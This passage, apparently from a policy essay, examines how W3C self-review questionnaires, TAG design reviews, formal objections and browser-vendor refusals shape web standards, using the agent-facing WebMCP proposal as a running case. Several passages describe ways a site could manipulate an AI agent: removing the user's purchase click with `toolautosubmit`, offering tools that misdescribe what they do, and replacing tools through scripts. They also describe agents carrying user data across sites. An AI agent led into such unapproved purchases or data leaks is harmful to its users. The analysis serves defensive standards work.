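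The biggest omission is purchases. W3C asks at length what a page can learn about a user, but it never asks whether a page could get an agent to spend the user's money, or whether the user would have to approve. The closest question is whether the feature lets sites weaken default security protections, and the answer given was "No", without explanation. Yet `toolautosubmit` lets a site remove the user's click on "Buy". The answer is defensible because a click on a shop's button isn't a security setting in the usual sense, but readers wouldn't learn from it that a site can remove that click.

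The open-ended final question, which asks what the questionnaire should have asked, worked better than most of the specific ones. WebMCP's answer warned that an agent visiting several sites may carry information from one to another, with or without WebMCP. It also noted that the corresponding part of the WebMCP specification was still marked "TODO".

### What the comments changed

Comments led to changes in at least six of the answers before the group approved them, but only one answer changed from "no" to "yes". Huang had written that WebMCP introduced no new way of running scripts, because a tool's callback is ordinary JavaScript that the page already contains. A commenter pointed out that other authorised sites could now trigger that code directly, which was fairly new for the web, and asked Jeffrey Yasskin of the TAG what the answer should be. Another commenter argued for "yes", and the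 authors agreed.

The other changes added detail. The answer on the browser's interface had covered only labels such as the read-only hint. It now also covers a tool's title and replies, which the browser may display beside its own buttons and text. The draft answer on private browsing was that no differences were expected. A commenter noticed that an agent might carry what it knows about the user into a private window, and the specification gained a passage on this.

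The most revealing exchange was about tools that make purchases or change accounts. Huang wrote in the draft that the risk was not specific to WebMCP. A commenter asked for some protection, even if only a recommendation, or else a plain statement that the design offered none. Huang didn't want to rule out future fixes, and the commenter replied that admitting the gap wouldn't do so. The final answer acknowledges that the specification has no formal guidance against misuse of such tools, and promises a hint for consequential actions, like the one in the shop's code.

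The complaint came up again in September, when Lola Odelola told her TAG colleagues that Nick Doty, who chairs a W3C privacy group, had opened several issues in WebMCP's repository. In issue 313, he objects that WebMCP provides no mitigations for some of its security and privacy problems (W3C TAG minutes). Finding the problems had been easier than mitigating them. In December 2025, Huang estimated that the group had identified 70% to 80% of the threats (W3C minutes, 2025).

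Some of the missing mitigations may be impossible to write into a browser interface, as Farolino argues. If so, agent makers should explain how they handle the risk. But the W3C's questionnaire goes to specification writers, who can answer "that is the agent's job" and end the discussion without anyone asking the agent's maker.

### Authors marking their own work

Critics of self-review complain that specification authors assess their own work and that a bad answer has no consequences. Some answers also contain little information. fantasai (2021) posted a set in which the answer to many questions, on personal information, stored state and new ways of running scripts, is just "No". Those answers may be right for a modest specification, but a reviewer can't tell a careful "no" from a hasty one without redoing the work.

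When Google's engineers fill in Chromium's *Web Platform Security Questionnaire*, a single "yes" means that the feature needs a security review. A feature can still skip that review if an engineer wrongly answers "no". The W3C has no such rule for its own questions, which are broader and often need a paragraph in reply, so a rule like this would be harder to apply.

WebMCP is weak evidence for the defence that the questions make authors think early. Huang had listed its dangers about seven months before the answers were ready. But the specification's security and privacy section was still empty when Chrome had an early version behind a flag, as Paola Di Maio complained on a W3C mailing list. So the authors thought early without much help from the questionnaire, and they built a prototype before they answered it. The prospect of outside review may have done more to get the section written.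 The section was among the materials that the group had approved by 25 June, when it decided to request reviews from the TAG and the privacy and security groups, according to the minutes of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026).

The stronger defence is that written answers give other people something to argue with. A commenter could point to a "No" under a particular question and get it changed in public. The considerations sections are useful in the same way. WebMCP's specification acknowledges that a tool may not do what its description says, a hazard that none of the 22 questions covers. WebKit's team then quoted this admission when arguing against the proposal, in a passage reproduced in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*.

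A completed questionnaire helps only if someone reads it in time. In July 2022 Amy Guy (2022) apologised on the TAG's behalf for a late review of a feature that had already shipped in Chromium. Its authors had answered the questionnaire, but their specification had no security or privacy considerations sections. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), neither the TAG nor the privacy reviewers had officially responded to WebMCP's answers by 20 August 2026. Sites in Chrome's origin trial were already registering tools by then.

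## How much force does a TAG review have?

The TAG publishes its opinion of the proposals it reviews, but it can't delay a release. W3C's *The Future of TAG Reviews & Other Output* (2024) records Daniel Appelquist, then a TAG member, telling a session in September 2024 that the group has no formal authority to block anything, though it may have given the impression that it does.

### From request to closing comment

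Anyone with a GitHub account can request a *design review* there by filling in a template and linking to an explainer. Browser engineers file many of the requests, partly because Chrome's release process includes a TAG review. W3C groups also request reviews of their specifications and charters. The TAG has mostly waited for requests since about 2013. Appelquist recalled that before then it had a reputation for being negative, and that people avoided asking for its help because they expected it to prolong their work.

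According to the W3C TAG's record, TAG member Christian Liebel told WebMCP's designers that reviewers sign up for the proposals that interest them, and that four had signed up for theirs. Reviewers read the explainer and any early specification text, and consider whether the feature belongs on the web at all. They discuss it in small calls, draft a comment and take it to the plenary, the meeting of the whole group. A "propose closing" label usually means that the reviewers are nearly done and that the plenary will close the review if everyone is happy with the outcome, as cynthia (2020) explained for the TAG.

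Appelquist said the TAG doesn't want to publish a resolution without consensus, and that time zones or one member's week away can delay agreement.

The closing comment usually includes a label. The TAG can reach "satisfied" quickly; Hu (2025) closed one review after a single call in which members found nothing of particular concern. "Unsatisfied" means that the TAG still disagrees with the design. "Satisfied with concerns" falls between the two and has also caused problems. Some reviews end without a verdict. Beeman (2025) closed one because the requesters had stopped replying, and Lafon (2025) closed another as "timed-out on TAG side".

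A proponent can ignore any of these labels. When two specification editors disagreed with the TAG about a name, Atanassov (2021) left the choice to them because the group's job was "to provide advice and not force an opinion".

### How many reviews, and how long they take

There seems to be no published count of TAG reviews by outcome, but GitHub's numbering gives a rough idea of the volume. A request from February 2025 is number 1052 and WebMCP's, from June 2026, is number 1238, so the TAG received at most 186 requests in those sixteen months, or about twelve a month. The true figure is lower because the TAG's own draft documents are numbered in the same sequence.

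The time a review takes varies widely. The TAG opened a review of the DOM standard, which defines how scripts read and change a page, in July 2021 and was still finishing it in February 2023. By then the reviewers had concluded that such large reviews came too late "for the effort to make a meaningful difference" (W3C TAG's *Pre-CR review* (2021)). W3C TAG's *Open reviews* lists request 523, "MiniApp Lifecycle", which must be older than the DOM request because the DOM request has a higher number, 658.

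A TAG review has less force when it arrives late. Atkins, an editor of CSS (the language that styles web pages), received naming suggestions a year after the review request and replied that it was far too late to rename anything that wasn't "genuinely broken" (Atkins, 2024).

Martin Thomson, then a TAG member, disputed that the group had too many requests to handle. He said in the 2024 session that the slow reviews were the hard ones, because people accept that an idea is good but demand extraordinary evidence that it is bad. If he is right, the TAG's most critical reviews will tend to arrive latest, when proponents have the most to lose by changing course.

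### First-Party Sets

*Cookies* are small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser and reads back later. *Third-party cookies* belong to another site whose content is on the page, often an advertiser's, which can use them to track people across the web. When Google was planning to block third-party cookies in Chrome, it proposed First-Party Sets, which would let a company declare that several of its domains belonged together and keep sharing cookies among them. AdExchanger explained in *Influential W3C Working Group Calls Privacy Sandbox Proposal 'Harmful'* that the publisher Meredith, for example, could have kept passing data between *People* and *Martha Stewart Living*.

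West (2019) requested the review that February. He had written the first draft of the W3C's self-review questionnaire, but ticked a box saying he was "somewhat familiar" with it and hadn't filled it in. The TAG closed the review but reopened it in February 2021 because a related proposal had applied the idea to cookies, which raised more questions (Beeman, 2021).

Two months later, the TAG called First-Party Sets "harmful to the web in its current form". It objected that Google was redefining "third-party" just as other browsers were restricting third-party cookies. It also warned that a browser could approve a set in the interest of websites or advertisers rather than users, and that the proposal was likely to favor large companies that, like Google, owned both a browser and many websites.

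The TAG gave up in June 2022. Guy wrote that its suggestions weren't "resulting in evolution of the feature" and that it still had concerns about privacy and about who would govern the sets. She admitted that the TAG hadn't been able to devise better governance either. Snyder, who works for the rival browser maker Brave, writes in *First-Party Sets* that the W3C's Privacy Community Group had just dropped the proposal too, because most of the browser vendors in it saw no way to standardise the idea while respecting privacy.

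Google did change the design substantially. In the first version, cookies would have flowed automatically within a set. In the version that shipped, a site has to request them through the Storage Access API, which other browsers already used. Google also replaced its test of common ownership with three categories of related sites, each with its own technical checks. It credited other browser vendors with the first change and feedback from the wider industry with the second, and didn't mention the TAG. The TAG's criticisms overlapped with theirs, so it may have had some influence, but its influence can't be separated from theirs.

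When the new version was ready for trials, Chromium's *Ready for Trial* listed the TAG's view as "Unsatisfied (outdated)", with a promise to request another review. *Intent to Ship* (Hofmann, 2023) listed it as "Pending" and linked to the review that Guy had closed nine months before. "Pending" may have referred to the promised review, but readers couldn't tell from it that the TAG had objected. Hofmann did report that Mozilla and WebKit both opposed the feature. Thomson, writing for Mozilla, asked Google not to ship it.

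Three API owners approved the release within three weeks. Google started with 1% of users in May 2023, then delayed the wider release for months solely to check whether the feature was slowing Chrome down. It began the full release that September under the new name Related Website Sets.

The TAG was still unhappy. According to a note on its original statement, which Thomson (2024) was helping to edit, Google had updated the proposal but the TAG's feedback had "not substantially changed".

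Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire the feature, which was the outcome the TAG wanted, but the reasons had little to do with the TAG's review. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) attributed the decision to low adoption and feedback about the feature's expected value. Chrome had already decided to keep third-party cookies, so few sites needed a workaround for losing them.

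### Device Bound Session Credentials

When someone logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie that keeps them logged in. A thief who copies the cookie can use the account without the password. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) ties the login to a secret key on the user's device. The cookies expire quickly, and the browser must prove that it still has the key before it can get a new one, so a stolen cookie soon stops working.

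Almost everyone liked the proposal's aim. Rubery (2025), a Google engineer, asked for an early review on 18 February 2025. Less than three weeks later he asked for an update, having added clearer privacy promises to the explainer to make the review easier. Lola Odelola (2025) asked the TAG's first questions in April.

The main dispute was whether the browser or the website's server should start the renewal of a cookie. In Google's design, the browser does it. The TAG preferred the server, and wanted separate parts that sites could combine as they liked. Thomson (2025) drafted an alternative along these lines in May and proposed closing the review as "unsatisfied". Rubery replied that Google's version made the browser more complicated but spared websites a lot of server work.

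The W3C published *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) as a Working Draft on 21 August, so the proposal was already on the standards track when the TAG closed its review two weeks later. Yasskin (2025) wrote that a modular design would protect future developers, but that nobody was willing to create it, "if we're even right that it exists", and that the TAG would close the review as "unsatisfied".

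When the engineers asked to ship DBSC in February 2026, they listed the TAG review as "Pending", although the TAG had closed it five months earlier. Rick Byers, one of the API owners, asked them to correct this to "unsatisfied". Chromium's form had no such option, so Rubery chose "Issues open" (Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026)).

After reading the TAG's comment, Byers asked whether the disagreement went beyond a preference for another architecture. Yasskin called the review "effectively a prediction" that a design tailored to Google's current partners would be easier for them to adopt but harder to adapt later. Byers replied that, in his experience, browsers recover more easily from designs that do too much for developers than from ones that do too little. He wrote that he respected the TAG's expertise but was "not going to lose any sleep" over shipping.

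Another API owner, Alex Russell, sympathised with the TAG. He gave the third and final approval for release in Chrome 145, assuming the team also intended to provide the separate parts. Two weeks later, Rubery told him there were no concrete plans to do so.

I would not describe this as

 ignoring advice, since Google's engineers discussed the TAG's argument in public and gave reasons for rejecting it. First-Party Sets received no such discussion in its own thread. Whether the TAG was right about DBSC will become clear only when sites need something that Google's partners didn't. Early reports don't settle it: Helme, in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, describes random logouts and sessions that silently lost their protection, but these are faults in today's version, and the TAG's prediction was about adapting it later.

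### When a review changes something

Hadley Beeman, a TAG member, gave an example in the 2024 session. The TAG noticed that part of TTML, a W3C format for subtitles, seemed to overlap with CSS, so it put the people responsible in touch and they resolved the overlap. Beeman offered few details and was describing her own group's success, but a body with a view of the whole web should catch this kind of problem, which neither group was well placed to see alone.

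Reviews often lead to smaller changes. Luke Warlow of the TAG thanked one proponent for adding what the group had requested to an explainer (Warlow, 2026). Appelquist (2023) closed another review as "satisfied" because the proponents appeared to be considering the issues it had raised, which is a fairly lenient standard.

Sam Goto, a Google engineer who has taken several features through review, told the 2024 session that early reviews had been "incredibly helpful" and late ones much less so. He also sends colleagues links to the TAG's design principles, which he said had often defused arguments. Many of those principles began as advice the TAG kept repeating in reviews, so a review that fails to change one feature may still influence later features.

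In the successful cases, the TAG asked for coordination or a clearer explanation. But with First-Party Sets it wanted Google to give up the central idea, and with DBSC it wanted a different architecture that nobody had offered to build.

### "Satisfied with concerns"

The TAG defines its "satisfied with concerns" label to mean that it is satisfied with the work overall "but requires changes", although it can't actually require them. In October 2026, Odelola pointed out that people read the label in two ways. Some think the TAG is satisfied but has concerns, and others think it is satisfied with how the proponents have dealt with the concerns. She said that TAG members had been confused too.

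Marcos Cáceres recalled that a group working on devices and sensors had noticed the "satisfied" in a TAG review and ignored the "concerns". Yves Lafon had seen this happen before, and said that fortunately the W3C's privacy reviewers had raised the same issue.

The discussion arose because Liebel needed a label for the WebMCP review and wanted neither "satisfied" nor "unsatisfied". One candidate was "proceed with caution", and Liebel suggested "concerns — non blocking". Beeman thought the existing definition was clear enough for use within the TAG. They did not settle on a name at that meeting on 12 October.

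Liebel's version is better because it puts the concerns first. "Proceed with caution" still lets a group in a hurry stop reading after "proceed". But no wording will help much if vendors reduce it to a status on their own forms. DBSC's label was clear, but Chromium's engineers had no way to select it.

### Whose opinion is it?

Many TAG members work for companies with a stake in what they review. When the TAG criticised First-Party Sets in 2021, it had members from Apple, Microsoft, Samsung and Intel, but none from Google. Thomson opposed the feature on Mozilla's behalf in 2023 and was editing the TAG's note about it in 2024.

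Cáceres is in a similar situation. He is one of the TAG's reviewers for WebMCP and has referred to things he wrote in WebKit's position on it, though he told colleagues that he had documented his concerns independently of that position. In July 2026 he commented on a Microsoft proposal to let websites offer to install themselves as apps. In reply, Paveza (2026) treated him largely as a representative of WebKit, which had long opposed the idea, and asked the TAG to stick to technical architecture.

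Paveza had a point about the overlap, but his request was also convenient. Part of the TAG's review is whether websites should have a capability at all, and limiting the review to architecture would assume that they should.

Employment doesn't reliably predict how members act, either. Yasskin works for Google, but he wrote the comment that closed the DBSC review as "unsatisfied" and defended the TAG's reasoning to Google's engineers when they wanted to ship. He also asked for changes to Thomson's critical draft (Yasskin (2025)), which might look like a vendor protecting its product. The need for consensus gives some protection because one company's employee can't issue a verdict alone, though one determined member may be able to delay one.

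The TAG sometimes waits for vendors before it decides. In June 2026, Warlow told a proponent that the group wanted WebKit's formal position first, because the proposal changed how focus behaves and it seemed worth making sure WebKit was convinced. In a passage quoted by Ziade (2025), a commenter on another review asked for official positions from Mozilla and WebKit, arguing that taking part in a Working Group isn't a reliable sign of support.

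TAG members have good reason to wait for browser vendors' views, because a feature that only one engine will ever support is bad for the web, however elegant it is, and engine developers know what it would take to build. But the TAG is supposed to judge proposals independently. If its members wait to hear what the vendors think and then agree with them, the proposal appears to have passed two checks when it has passed only one.

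### Would more force help?

Several people in the 2024 session thought the TAG was already too much like a gate. Mark Nottingham argued that when people treat a review as a barrier, they expect too much of it and the TAG spends too long on it. He wanted it to be one contribution to a wider consensus, which would ease tension. Lea Verou, a TAG member, complained that some people requested reviews only as a formality, then said they couldn't change the specification because they weren't its editors. Philippe Le Hegaret of the W3C said he would be content if the TAG sometimes didn't respond.

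The TAG's history before 2013 supports the case against giving it a veto. People avoided the TAG when they thought it would slow them down, and a veto would give them more reason to stay away, or to arrive with a finished design and a lawyerly explainer. Engineers can also be more candid about a design's weaknesses with reviewers who can't block it.

This is a better explanation of why people ask for advice than of why they would follow it. Google had little to lose by ignoring the TAG on First-Party Sets, and it released the feature even though two competing browser vendors agreed with the TAG. Advice seems to work when the proponent shares the reviewer's goals. Linss (2024) closed the TAG's review of Topics, another Google advertising proposal, by noting that the two sides disagreed about the goals.

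Goto suggested making early reviews mandatory and later ones optional. That would help with problems like Atkins's, where good advice arrived after the names were settled. It wouldn't have changed much for DBSC, which requested an early review, received a detailed alternative within three months and shipped with its own design anyway.

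## What can a formal objection stop?

The W3C has to settle a formal objection, whereas proponents can ignore a TAG review. If the objector wins, the W3C's decision is void. TAG members have power here too, because they sit on the body that rules on objections. But an objection can only target a decision the W3C makes, and others make many of the decisions that affect users.

### Who can object, and how

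Anyone can register a formal objection, even someone with no connection to a W3C Member. Under the November 2023 edition of W3C's Process Document (W3C, 2023), an individual can appeal any decision made under the Process unless that decision has its own appeal route. Objections can therefore target a Working Group's technical choices, a new or changed charter, or a document's advance to Recommendation. The edition in force since August 2025 fine-tuned the procedure, as W3C announced, but did not replace it.

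The objector must identify the decision, summarise the issue and give reasons. They should also propose changes that would satisfy them, though these can be vague. W3C's guide to the procedure puts the burden of persuasion on the objector, so someone who writes only that a proposal "is bad for privacy" shouldn't expect others to work out why.

Members voting on a charter can dissent only by filing a formal objection. A browser vendor's previously published "oppose" position doesn't count as dissent in the vote unless the vendor's representative also files one.

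W3C staff then have up to 90 days to look for a settlement. If they fail, they must start forming a *Council* to decide the case, and it should convene within another 45 days. If the Council hasn't ruled 45 days after that, its chair must tell Members about the delay. Six months can therefore pass before anyone has to report a delay, and the Council has no binding deadline for ruling.

The W3C would prefer to settle most disputes earlier. In 2025 it introduced an early round of comment on draft charters. The round lasts from 28 days to six months, and the person running it must resolve every issue filed, according to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*.

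### How a Council decides

The W3C forms a new Council for each case, made up of the members of the TAG and the Advisory Board, an elected group that advises on how the W3C runs. The prospective members vote on whether to dismiss any of their number, and no one can vote on their own dismissal. A conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify anyone.

Employees of Google or Apple can therefore rule on a dispute in which their employer has a stake. W3C (2023) argues that automatic exclusion would tempt people to pass on their opinions privately to keep their seats, and that a smaller Council would have less expertise and legitimacy. If the Council has to vote, two members with the same employer who vote the same way count as one. But Councils try to decide by consensus, and this safeguard only applies to votes.

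The Council's discussions are confidential. Its report must give the ruling and the reasons, include any minority opinions, and name everyone who took part or was dismissed, but it can't reveal who took which side. If the objection is to a public document, the report is public too.

If the Council overrules the objection, the original decision stands. If it upholds the objection, the decision is overturned, and the people responsible for it can make a different proposal. The Council can suggest a fix but can't impose one. In unusual cases, the Council's potential members can skip the full procedure by unanimously adopting the staff's recommendation, or vote by a two-thirds majority to let someone else decide.

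Members can appeal the ruling within three weeks. If at least 5% of them support the appeal, all Members vote. Under the 2023 rules, the ruling was overturned if more Members voted to reject it than to approve it. The 2025 edition raised the threshold for low-turnout votes.

### When the Director decided

Before 2023, the W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, or someone acting for him made the final decision on formal objections. In *My Formal Objection to WAI-ARIA*, standards editor Anne van Kesteren (2011) described objecting to a specification that helps screen readers interpret web pages. He found the process "really painful", and said his comments would disappear into a committee and come back weeks later. He wrote that Berners-Lee's appointee usually handled objections by then and typically sided with the Working Group.

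Objectors could also face a long wait for a hearing. W3C's *Formal Objection*, a guide for the group finishing HTML5, said the Director would first consider objections when the group asked to advance to Candidate Recommendation. Browser makers might have implemented the disputed feature by then.

The W3C tried Councils in five cases before making them permanent. Councils replaced the Director, Tim Berners-Lee, in deciding formal objections, so the decision no longer rested with one person. This mattered because, in the most bitter dispute of his time as Director, Berners-Lee had publicly defended the proposal before he ruled on it.

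### Encrypted Media Extensions

Film studios often require streaming services to use *digital rights management* (DRM), software that restricts what viewers can do with a video. Websites used to provide DRM through plug-ins such as Microsoft's Silverlight. In 2012, Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which lets a web page work with DRM software supplied with the browser.

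When the browser finds an encrypted video, it notifies the page. The page gets a licence request from the DRM software, called a *content decryption module*, and sends it to the streaming service. The service returns a licence, which the page passes to the module so it can decrypt the video. EME standardises these exchanges but not the module, which is usually proprietary.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the W3C in 2013 and formally objected to including work on playing protected video in the HTML Working Group's charter. Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, decided that it was within the group's scope. The EFF later concentrated on limiting the harm.

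The EFF's main concern was section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts people from bypassing DRM even when they don't intend to infringe copyright. A researcher who looked for security flaws in a decryption module could be sued by its maker. So could someone who bypassed the module to adjust a film's colours for colour-blind viewers, or to find flashes that might trigger seizures. The EFF proposed that W3C Members working on EME promise not to use such laws against people who bypassed DRM for lawful purposes. Members couldn't agree on the promise.

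Berners-Lee overruled the objections in July 2017. In February of that year, he had argued that studios would use DRM whatever the W3C did, and that people were better off watching in a browser than in a separate app because a browser could limit what the DRM software learned about them. The W3C encouraged companies to adopt voluntary practices for handling security researchers' reports, which protected the researchers much less than a promise not to sue would have.

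The EFF then launched the first Members' appeal in the W3C's history. Of the 185 Members who voted, 108 supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published EME as a Recommendation on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day.

If the EFF had won, the W3C would have withheld its endorsement, but browsers would still have supported EME. Chrome, Internet Explorer, Safari and Firefox had all shipped versions of it by 2015. The EFF had leverage only because those companies wanted a Recommendation, and they didn't want one enough to give up the right to sue.

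### Decentralized Identifiers

In the next big dispute, over *decentralized identifiers* (DIDs), it was browser vendors who objected. A DID is an address that identifies a person, organisation or thing and is meant to work without a central registry. It leads to a document containing, for example, the public keys that let the owner prove control of the DID. Part of the address names a *method*, a set of rules for creating, finding and updating the identifier. Some methods use a blockchain, while others use an ordinary website.

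The W3C's specification defined the format of the addresses and documents but left the methods to others. When it reached Members for final approval in 2021, Google, Apple and Mozilla objected. Developers had registered dozens of methods but the W3C had standardised none, so the objectors doubted that systems using different methods would work together. Mozilla argued that the design encouraged people to invent new methods instead of agreeing on existing ones. It also objected to the energy used by methods built on proof-of-work blockchains, in which computers compete to solve puzzles.

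The W3C overruled the formal objections to Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) on 30 June 2022. The decision was still a Director's decision, made on Berners-Lee's behalf, rather than a Council's. The W3C accepted that the lack of standardised methods was a problem, but found that the common format was useful enough to publish and that the balance favoured the developers already building on it. It wanted the next Working Group to standardise some methods and show that they worked together. Members could then consider decentralisation and energy use when they reviewed those methods. DIDs became a Recommendation the following month.

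The objectors had a reasonable point, but they made it late. The group's 2019 charter had put individual methods out of scope, so the objectors were asking for work the group hadn't been allowed to do. An objection to the charter could have changed the scope before anyone wrote the specification.

The next charter was also contested. In an objection that Le Hégaret forwarded to a public list, an organisation complained that W3C staff had sent Members a draft without first looking for the version that the group's participants objected to least.

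### What Councils have decided

W3C's index of rulings lists ten cases under the permanent system, five of them about charters. Councils overruled objections in five cases and upheld them in one. In three others, the potential Council members unanimously adopted the staff's recommendation, and in the remaining case, about a charter for advertising technology, they delegated the decision to W3C's chief executive. These figures understate how often objectors get some of what they want, because cases that staff settle never reach a Council.

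The successful objection concerned the Vibration API, which lets a web page make a phone vibrate. In May 2024, Cáceres (2024) of Apple formally objected to keeping it as a current standard. He pointed out that calling the API in Firefox no longer made a phone vibrate, that no other browser maker had shown interest in years, and that sites could combine vibration with other capabilities to track people. The W3C then proposed marking the standard obsolete, meaning that it no longer had enough market relevance to recommend.

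An unnamed W3C Member objected to making the Vibration API specification obsolete. In the objection, which W3C published, the Member argued that developers were still using the feature and that removing capabilities would make the web less viable for building apps. The W3C staff's *Team report on Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation* (2025) recommended overruling the objection, partly because browser makers that had dropped the feature were unlikely to restore it without further work on the specification.

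The Council sided with the objector, so the Vibration API remains a Recommendation. But in a passage that Le Hégaret sent to the public list, the Council also predicted that some Members would object when the responsible group next renewed its charter, unless there was a concrete plan to ship vibration in several major browser engines. It suggested that the group write down its plan and its reasons.

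A Council is evidently willing to overrule the staff. But its one ruling in favour of an objector protected a capability, websites' ability to make phones vibrate, and did not change which browsers supported it.

Objections to charters have sometimes produced more practical results. Apple and Mozilla objected when the group responsible for subtitle formats renewed its charter. The experimental Council suggested a compromise instead of ruling immediately. The group accepted it after talks with Apple, and Apple withdrew its objection, according to W3C's *Council Report on the Formal Objections Against the Timed Text Working Charter* (2023). Mozilla thought the changes were too weak and continued to press for different rules on when features could advance.

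When an objection fails at the charter stage, later arguments can be narrower. The Digital Credentials API lets a website request identity documents, such as a driving licence, from a digital wallet. One Council overruled an objection to adding it to a Working Group's charter. By June 2026 another Council was considering whether the specification could refer to part of an international standard that might not be freely available online (W3C (2026)). It overruled that objection too. The reference mattered to anyone who wanted to build the feature without buying the standard, but it was a much smaller question than whether websites should request people's identity documents at all.

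### Decisions that an objection can't reach

The Process Document governs the W3C's formal decisions. Community Groups have a separate process, and browser vendors decide for themselves what to release. Here is what that means for an agent-facing capability:

| Decision | Who makes it? | Can a formal objection stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Community Group starts work on it | The group | No |
| A vendor begins an origin trial | The vendor | No |
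| A Working Group's charter adds it | The W3C, after Members review the charter | Yes |
| The specification becomes a Candidate Recommendation | The Working Group, with staff approval | Yes |
| The specification becomes a Recommendation | The W3C, after Members review it | Yes |
| A vendor turns it on for everyone | The vendor | No |

The first step, bringing a proposal into a Community Group, is easy. WebMCP entered the Web Machine Learning Community Group through an update to the group's charter, which its chair, Kostiainen, sent to participants for review in August 2025. Starting a new group is easy too. W3C's public announcements list three created on 3 and 4 June 2026 alone for work on agents, covering their memory, trust between them, and what they declare about themselves.

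An objection can't undo a release either. If a Council upholds an objection to something the W3C has already published, staff gain no new power to "unpublish" it, and they have even less power over code in somebody's browser.

### Objecting to a charter that covers agents

A formal objection first becomes possible when someone proposes an agent-facing capability as a Working Group deliverable. W3C staff had done this for WebMCP by June 2026, according to W3C's *WebML WG Teleconference* (2026). When the Director still had the final say, Michael Champion of Microsoft argued on a W3C list that this was a sensible time to object. He doubted that formal objections to individual technical features were worth the trouble. But when the W3C creates a group, its Members have to make a value judgement about whether the proposed work would improve the web and deserves people's time.

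Objectors should read the charter's scope as carefully as its list of deliverables. Under the 2023 rules, staff could add a deliverable within the existing scope without another review by Members, provided they announced it and explained why. The 2025 edition clarified which amendments need Members' approval. If the scope covered "interfaces for AI agents" in general, a capability much riskier than WebMCP might be added later as an ordinary deliverable. Objectors could still challenge it, but they would have to notice it first and could no longer argue that it was out of scope.

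An objection to a charter can also delay unrelated work. The W3C doesn't normally let a group's documents enter the standards track or become Candidate Recommendations while Members are reviewing its charter or awaiting the result. The Web Machine Learning Working Group, for example, mainly works on an interface for running AI models efficiently on a user's device. If someone objected to an agent-facing deliverable in the group's charter, people working on that interface might have to wait too. They would have a reason to push for a compromise or for removing the disputed item from the charter.

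The group wouldn't have to close in the meantime. According to W3C's *Web Machine Learning Working Group*, its current charter lasts until 30 April 2027, and staff can extend a charter without changing its scope.

A Council could uphold the objection and recommend terms for the next attempt, but it couldn't write conditions into the new charter itself. Staff would have to make sure someone dealt with the problem adequately before treating the objection as settled. Documents also can't advance unless they reflect relevant Council decisions. A recommendation attached to a successful objection is therefore harder to ignore than the same recommendation in a TAG review.

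One possible term is to list the capability as *tentative*. An earlier draft charter for the same Working Group made tentative work depend on progress in the Community Group, interest from multiple implementers, and consensus among participants (W3C). In January 2025, the group said it wasn't ready to list several newer AI interfaces even as tentative deliverables (W3C's *Advance notice*).

A Council could also recommend limiting the specification's scope or setting tests it has to pass. For WebMCP, it might suggest leaving out the `toolautosubmit` attribute, which lets a site remove the user's final click, until the group has agreed how people should approve purchases. Or it might suggest delaying Candidate Recommendation until the group has specified defences against scripts that replace a site's tools. Both conditions apply to what the group writes, so they would be much easier to enforce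 than a rule telling every agent maker how to store a user's email. Many agent makers may never join the group or claim to follow its specification.

### Would the work just go somewhere else?

People who want to let contested work into a Working Group often argue that refusing it sends it somewhere with fewer checks. Atkinson had security concerns about WebMCP, but he told his TAG colleagues in July 2026 that people wanted to build something like it and he didn't want to push them into doing it "in less safe ways" (W3C TAG). Hadley Beeman later said she expected the work to happen even if the TAG said it shouldn't, though she didn't think this was a reason to endorse it.

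EME gives their argument some support. The published standard limits EME to secure connections, and requires that any identifiers the DRM software exposes differ between websites and that users can erase them. Private agreements between studios and browser makers might not have included those protections. But the EFF didn't get the promise it wanted for researchers, and opponents lost the chance to make the W3C withhold its name from the standard.

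The argument that the W3C must accept WebMCP or lose influence over it assumes that agents will use WebMCP. Cáceres questioned that assumption in September, when he told the TAG that even if agents are going to use websites, they might use other solutions. The argument can also justify too much, because any company large enough to build a feature alone could make the same argument.

WebMCP is already being developed in a Community Group, where formal objections don't apply, so refusing to charter it would leave the work there rather than move it. Its designers would miss out on the W3C's endorsement and the broader patent commitments that come with a Working Group. But they could keep publishing drafts without having to respond formally to substantive comments or resolve objections before advancing the specification, as a Working Group must.

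Members have good reason not to use a formal objection simply to keep an agent-facing capability out of the W3C. If it is kept out permanently, they can't object to it later, because the W3C will have no further decisions to make about it. Letting it in without conditions and planning to object at the end is also risky, as Google, Apple and Mozilla found with decentralized identifiers (DIDs). The charter review is a better time to bargain, because the proponents still need the other Members' agreement and can change the design without breaking a published standard.

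The bargaining works only if the proponents want a standard more than they dislike the terms. A formal objection doesn't delay a release. If a Council took six months to decide whether WebMCP belonged in a charter, Google could spend those six months signing up more websites.

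## When does one browser vendor's refusal keep a capability off the web?

A browser vendor that dislikes a capability can decline to implement it, without filing an objection or persuading a Council. This *vendor veto* has no formal standing at the W3C. It always keeps the capability out of the vendor's own browser, but it may not keep it off the rest of the web, because another vendor can release the capability anyway. The longest test so far concerns a group of interfaces that let websites communicate with hardware. Chrome has had the oldest of them since 2015, and Apple still refuses to implement any of them.

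### What the labels mean

Mozilla rates other people's proposals "positive", "neutral" or "negative". It uses "defer" when it takes no position and "under consideration" while it gathers information. "Negative" means Mozilla thinks pursuing the work in its current form would be bad for the web. Like WebKit's positions, these are opinions and not promises about what Mozilla will build.

Mozilla's older, blunter labels included "important", "worth prototyping", "non-harmful" and "harmful", so older articles often report that Mozilla considers some interface "harmful". In January 2020 a contributor proposed a "mixed" label in *consider adding mixed status*. Reviewers who liked most of a specification but found one part harmful might compromise on "non-harmful", which sounded kinder than their written explanation. The TAG has had similar trouble with "satisfied with concerns". Mozilla's current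 list still has no "mixed" label.

At WebKit, a contributor's comment doesn't count as the project's position until someone assigns a label. Contributors also tag their concerns. In mid-2024, a request about the gyroscope and related sensors carried six of WebKit's "concerns" tags, including privacy, battery use and duplication of an existing feature. WebKit can also oppose a proposal for reasons other than privacy. It opposed `@nest`, a proposed addition to CSS, with tags for duplication and usability.

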